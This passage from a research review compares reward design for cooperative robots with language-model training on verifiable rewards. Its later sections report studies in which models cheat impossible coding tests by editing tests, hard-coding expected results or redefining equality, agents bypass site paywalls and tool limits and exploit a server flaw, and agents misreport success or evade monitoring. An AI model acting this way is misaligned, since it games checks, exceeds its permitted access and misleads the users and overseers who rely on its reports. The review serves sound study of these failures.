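*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that assistance games represent uncertainty about which reward a person has but assume that there is one. If some human values cannot be compared on a single scale, there is no true θ to find. The objection matters less for a choice between boxes than for orders that involve deeper conflicts of values.

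### What each approach asks of the designer

A designer who rewards compliance directly needs either a bonus and penalty above the break-even amount or a separate reward for instructed episodes. Both options require a reliable way to check whether the robots obeyed, but neither requires a theory of why people give orders. However, the robots will follow mistaken orders as readily as good ones. If the coded reward was right, each mistaken order they follow loses 280 points of real value, whatever bonus they receive.

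To infer the reward from an order, the designer needs a set of possible rewards that includes the right one, a prior probability for each, and a model of how people choose their orders. The model of people is hard to get right. Assistants that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with near-optimal simulated builders did worst when paired with other simulated people. The near-optimal builders finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. The team's more realistic model needed recordings of real people building.

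Inference could make coordination easier. If both robots hear the order and start with the same prior, they reach the same belief and can plan the switch together. But the 2016 game has only one robot, and two robots with different information might reach different conclusions.

Reading an instruction as evidence does not remove the difficulty of learning from a weak signal. A designer could train the robots on the Box Pushing example by drawing one of the two rewards in each episode, generating orders with the probabilities in the table, and giving the robots the reward that was drawn. Robots that always pushed the big box would average 270 points, and robots that used the order perfectly would average 274. The 4-point gain from using the order is easy to miss, especially for robots that rarely go to the small boxes.

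Separating prediction from action, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, could help. A predictor trained to predict which reward was drawn learns from every episode that contains an order, even if the robots spent the whole episode pushing the big box. The robots could then use the prediction to plan, without first discovering by chance that obeying is rewarded.

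## Language models trained on checkable rewards

The robots in Box Pushing have to discover what an instruction means for their rewards. A language model can usually explain an instruction correctly before anyone trains it with rewards, but it may still learn to do something else during that training. Developers now train many models on checkable rewards. For example, a program compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs tests on code the model has written. The program may not check whether the model followed other instructions, such as to answer in under 500 words or to leave a certain file alone.

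### Three ways to reward an answer

Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of maths problems when it ignores a word limit. Following a mild limit leaves less room for working and lowers the share to 60%, and following a strict one lowers it to 45%. The table shows the average reward per problem.

| Reward | Ignores the limit | Obeys a mild limit | Obeys a strict limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for a correct answer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
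| 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.2 for obeying | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1 only for an answer that is correct and obeys | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The first reward has the same fault as reading the robots an instruction without changing the points. The model would gain nothing by obeying a limit, even if the limit had no effect on accuracy.

With the second reward, obeying the word limit yields less expected reward than ignoring it if obeying lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Box Pushing has the same break-even condition, except that delivering a small box rules out the main reward, while obeying a word limit only makes it less likely.

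With the third reward, ignoring the limit earns nothing, so obeying is better whenever the model has any chance of solving the problem. But rewarded answers can be very rare at first. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that obeyed all its instructions on 10% of problems and averaged 1.2% accuracy on maths benchmarks. If obeying and answering correctly were independent, only one answer in about 800 would earn the reward. With eight attempts at each problem, 99% of problems would produce no rewarded answer.

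A designer can also make one reward depend on another. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, report that when one objective is much easier than the others, models often concentrate on it whatever weights the designer chooses. Their remedy is to give the easier reward only when the answer also meets the harder objective. If the 0.2 for obeying depends on a correct answer, the model gets nothing for a useless answer that obeys. This also weakens the incentive to obey, because an obedient model now averages a reward of 1.2 times its accuracy. It needs an accuracy above 58% to beat 0.70, so obeying yields less reward than disobeying once it lowers accuracy by about 12 points, instead of 20.

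A designer who prioritizes the instruction could instead reward correctness only in answers that obey it, while still giving 0.2 for obeying alone. Answers that ignore the limit would then get no reward, and the model could learn to obey before it could solve the problems.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that answers with little content could get full marks on tests that check only whether instructions were followed. Publicly released models trained on such checks followed more instructions but gave worse answers. Yoon and colleagues added a bonus based on how likely an answer is, which improved compliance while keeping quality near or above its earlier level.

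### Comparing answers within a group

Rewards of 1 and 0.2 do not always have the effect that their sizes suggest. In a common training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to one question. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose correctness and obedience each earn 1 point, and the designer adds the points together before this calculation. Liu and colleagues give the example of a group with two answers. If their totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, so an answer that meets both objectives is reinforced no more strongly than an answer that meets one.

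The GDPO method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. Total rewards of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across many questions without changing their order.

The difference matters more when few answers obey the instruction. For example, only one answer in a group of eight might obey it, and that answer might be wrong.

| Answers | Total reward | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GDPO |
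| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One obeys but is wrong | 1 | 0.72 | 1.54 |
| Four are correct but disobey | 1 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Three are wrong and disobey | 0 | −1.21 | −1.29 |

GRPO treats the obedient answer and the four correct ones alike, but GDPO reinforces the obedient answer most because it is the only obedient one.

Normalising each reward separately can still give different answers the same advantage. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so all the totals are 1. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards cancel and all three answers get an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages.

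Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies small bonuses. If all eight answers in a group are correct and four of them obey, a bonus of 0.2 produces advantages of about 0.94 and −0.94. A bonus of 0.002 would produce the same advantages. If correctness also varies, with two answers for each combination of correctness and obedience, the 0.2 bonus raises an answer's advantage by only 0.37, while being correct raises it by 1.83. The bonus therefore has its strongest effect on problems that the model always solves or never solves.

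Some developers leave out the division. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and one for the right format. Without the division, the model learned to make the right calls about as well as with GDPO, but it never mastered the format. GDPO did better than GRPO on both rewards over five runs. On maths problems with a length limit, GDPO raised accuracy on a competition test by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more answers within the limit.

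These experiments show that the training method can lose information about which reward an answer earned. They are less informative about dominant rewards, because a model can often follow a format or length limit and still solve the problem.

### Training on mathematics

A reward for correctness alone doesn't favour disobedience unless obeying instructions lowers accuracy, so compliance might stay the same during training. To measure compliance, Fu and colleagues built MathIF, a set of 420 problems from primary-school to competition level. Each comes with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a closing phrase.

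Of the 23 reasoning models tested, most of which write out their working before they answer, Qwen3-14B was the best at following instructions. It obeyed all of them on 51% of problems. Its accuracy fell from 71% without the instructions to 64% with them, and most of the other models lost accuracy too.

Fu and colleagues then trained four models themselves. Some versions imitated 18,000 worked solutions from a larger model, some learned from a reward for correct answers, and some did both. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-7B:

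| Training | Obeyed all instructions | Average maths accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reward | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reward only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reward, with 0.1 extra for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Most of the damage in the second and third rows came from imitation, before the model received any reward. Training a model to copy solutions to ordinary maths problems does little to teach it to attend to added instructions, much as robots learned little from sentences when the scene already showed what to do.

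For the other three models, training on reward alone lowered compliance by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Chance could explain changes of this size, because a score near 10% on 420 problems has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that maths training can weaken compliance, but not that it always does.

Long reasoning may be part of the cause. When Fu and colleagues trained another small model with a limit of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, it obeyed all the instructions on 19% of problems and averaged 29% accuracy. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it obeyed them all on 14% of problems and averaged 40% accuracy. The instruction may have less influence when thousands of words separate it from the answer.

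To test this, they repeated the instructions at the end of the model's reasoning. Qwen3-32B then obeyed all of them on 59% of problems, up from 44%, while its accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. So the model had been capable of obeying more often, but with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for obeying, its average reward would have fallen from 0.79 to 0.76. The bonus for obeying would have to be above 0.4 for the repetition to raise the average reward, and above 2 for a smaller model whose accuracy fell nine percentage points and whose compliance rose less than five.

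Later studies suggest that the trade-off may not be fixed. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that a model trained only to follow instructions also got better at maths. Its score rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points on one benchmark and by about 4 points on a competition, or only about one more problem out of 30.

*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) examines whether training preserves answers that are both correct and compliant with instructions, which is what people need. Separate averages for correctness and compliance may not show how often the two occur together. If 60% of answers are correct and 40% are compliant, anywhere from 0% to 40% could be both.

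Models also often fail to follow instructions about their reasoning, which a check of the final answer would not cover. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the language, format or length of the reasoning, and even the best open model tested followed them less than 25% of the time. Most of these experiments used small or open models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the current leading models.

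### When the tests contradict the instruction

In some coding tasks, a model that obeys its instructions cannot get any reward. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks so that no correct program could pass them. In some versions they changed one expected result, and in others they added a test that contradicts an existing one. They told the models to follow the written description and not to modify the tests. A model can pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

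When one test's expected result was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of short programming problems. When tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54% of the software project tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected result, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested newer models on 20 small tasks. One task's description says to ignore case and punctuation when checking for palindromes, but one of the task's five tests expects "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama" to fail. The models had to follow the description and leave the test file alone, but they also learned that the task would count as accepted when all the tests passed. Each model completed 120 runs, some with mentions of earlier failures,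 a possible shutdown or a human auditor.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs that clearly reported the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |

In 97% of the cheating runs, the models recognised in their reasoning that the test conflicted with the description, so they had not misunderstood the task. Their stated views also did not predict their behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas about work but cheated in 86% of the coding runs.

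A model with a zero in the table may still cheat at times. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 short problems from ImpossibleBench in which one result had been changed.

None of these experiments trained the models, and outsiders don't know exactly which rewards the developers used. But training on tests could teach this behaviour even if few of the tests are wrong. Suppose 2% of the training tasks contain a faulty test. A model that writes special cases for them raises its average reward by only 0.02. GRPO, however, compares each answer with other answers to the same task, so successes on other tasks do not reduce the advantage given to cheating. If one of eight answers to a task with a faulty test passes by cheating, its advantage is 2.47, compared with 0.94 for a correct answer to a task that the model solves half the time.

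Developers could remove contradictory tasks before training. *SpecGuard* (2026) translates a task's description and tests into the proof language Lean and tries to prove that no program can satisfy both. This would not catch tests that are consistent with the description but incomplete. In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' *SpecBench* (2026), which covers 30 large programming tasks, all the leading agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap was larger for smaller models.

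### Do clearer instructions help?

Ozer and Nti repeated their experiment with a short added instruction to follow the description when a test contradicted it, leave the test failing, and report the conflict. No model cheated in 280 runs. Under the original wording, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of the comparable runs.

The original wording named a goal and a rule without ranking them. All the models could follow the rule, but with this wording five put the goal first. Warning these five about an auditor worked less reliably. It reduced cheating from 97% to 75% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, and made little or no difference for the other three.

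Zhong and colleagues had also found that wording had large effects. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to follow the description and not to modify the tests. When they were also told to stop and explain any flawed test, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Ghosh found that a sentence forbidding special cases reduced cheating by Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 22 of 60 tasks to 1.

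The stricter instructions helped less on real software projects, reducing cheating by GPT-5 from 66% to 54% and by Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50%. Letting the models end the task by asking for human help reduced GPT-5's rate further, to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues also nearly eliminated successful cheating by hiding the tests, though the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

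*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on seven tasks from real projects. The instructions said not to modify the tests, and a message warned that correct code could not pass them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made no edits to the tests in 46 runs without further information or pressure. This is limited evidence of obedience, because Zhang counted only edits to the tests. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in its own code but never edited a test.

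So a clear order of priority can prevent much of this behaviour, at least in small tasks. But a person can only set that order if they foresee the conflict, and a model's habits still matter when nobody has set one.

### Restrictions in real use

Outside such tests, a restriction may block an agent from finishing its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In some, Claude reached data that a website had placed behind a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.

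Anthropic judged the effects minimal and much less serious than earlier security incidents. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

As with the big box, the agent in these cases kept pursuing a goal it should have given up. But a paywall or a limit in a tool is not a direct instruction from the user. The cases also do not show whether rewards during training caused the behaviour.

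Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions to measure how common the behaviour is, which a collection of incidents can't show. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable a test, then disabled it without telling the user.

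This is far below the rates in impossible tasks, as expected, since most real tasks have an honest solution. Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling the agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose shifted their results in one direction, and telling them an incorrect purpose shifted their results in the other. As in the coding tasks, the agents' understanding of the goal had a large effect.

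### How far the comparison with the robots goes

A model rewarded only for passing tests is in much the same position as robots that get 300 points for the big box whatever a person tells them. In both cases, low compliance alone is not enough to tell whether the reward was ambiguous or too small.

With language models, however, an experimenter can investigate this without retraining. Ozer and Nti changed only the instructions, and the cheating stopped. The models' training rewards had therefore not made them prefer passing tests over following instructions in every situation. The robots that Lin and colleagues trained do not understand a sentence about priorities as language models do, and would have to learn its meaning from rewards too.

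Language models also start with more of the behaviour that the designer wants than the robots, which rarely switched to the small boxes together. Even the small models in MathIF sometimes followed every instruction, so training has some obedient answers to reward.

The errors in learning also differ. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt and does not use value estimates, so the cross-contamination that MAVIC corrects cannot arise in the same way, and questions without an instruction do not dilute the comparison. However, GRPO can make it unclear which reward an answer earned, or turn a rare reward for cheating into a strong signal.

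Another difference is that earning the large reward by delivering the big box is the aim when nobody gives an instruction, whereas earning it by passing a faulty test is never what the person wanted.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a team of language-model agents shares a score and receives an instruction that lowers it. *The Troy Moment* comes closest. In one part, three agents worked on the same code and could post messages to each other. They were told not to modify the tests, but correct code could not pass all the tests as written. Teams of three different models identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents usually checked a teammate's diagnosis before acting on it.

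Even this differs from Box Pushing, because a single agent could edit the tests and get a pass for the whole team, while the big box moves only if both robots push. Another difference is that the agents had to respond to a contradiction and did not train together on a shared reward.

In other team experiments, agents are told to do what the score rewards. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tells agents to maximise the group's revenue, although an agent that shares information gains nothing itself. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), each agent earns 0.50 if the whole team chooses safe answers, as instructed. To study instructions that conflict with the score, researchers could train teams on a shared reward for passing tests, tell them to leave a faulty test failing, and vary the reward for doing so.
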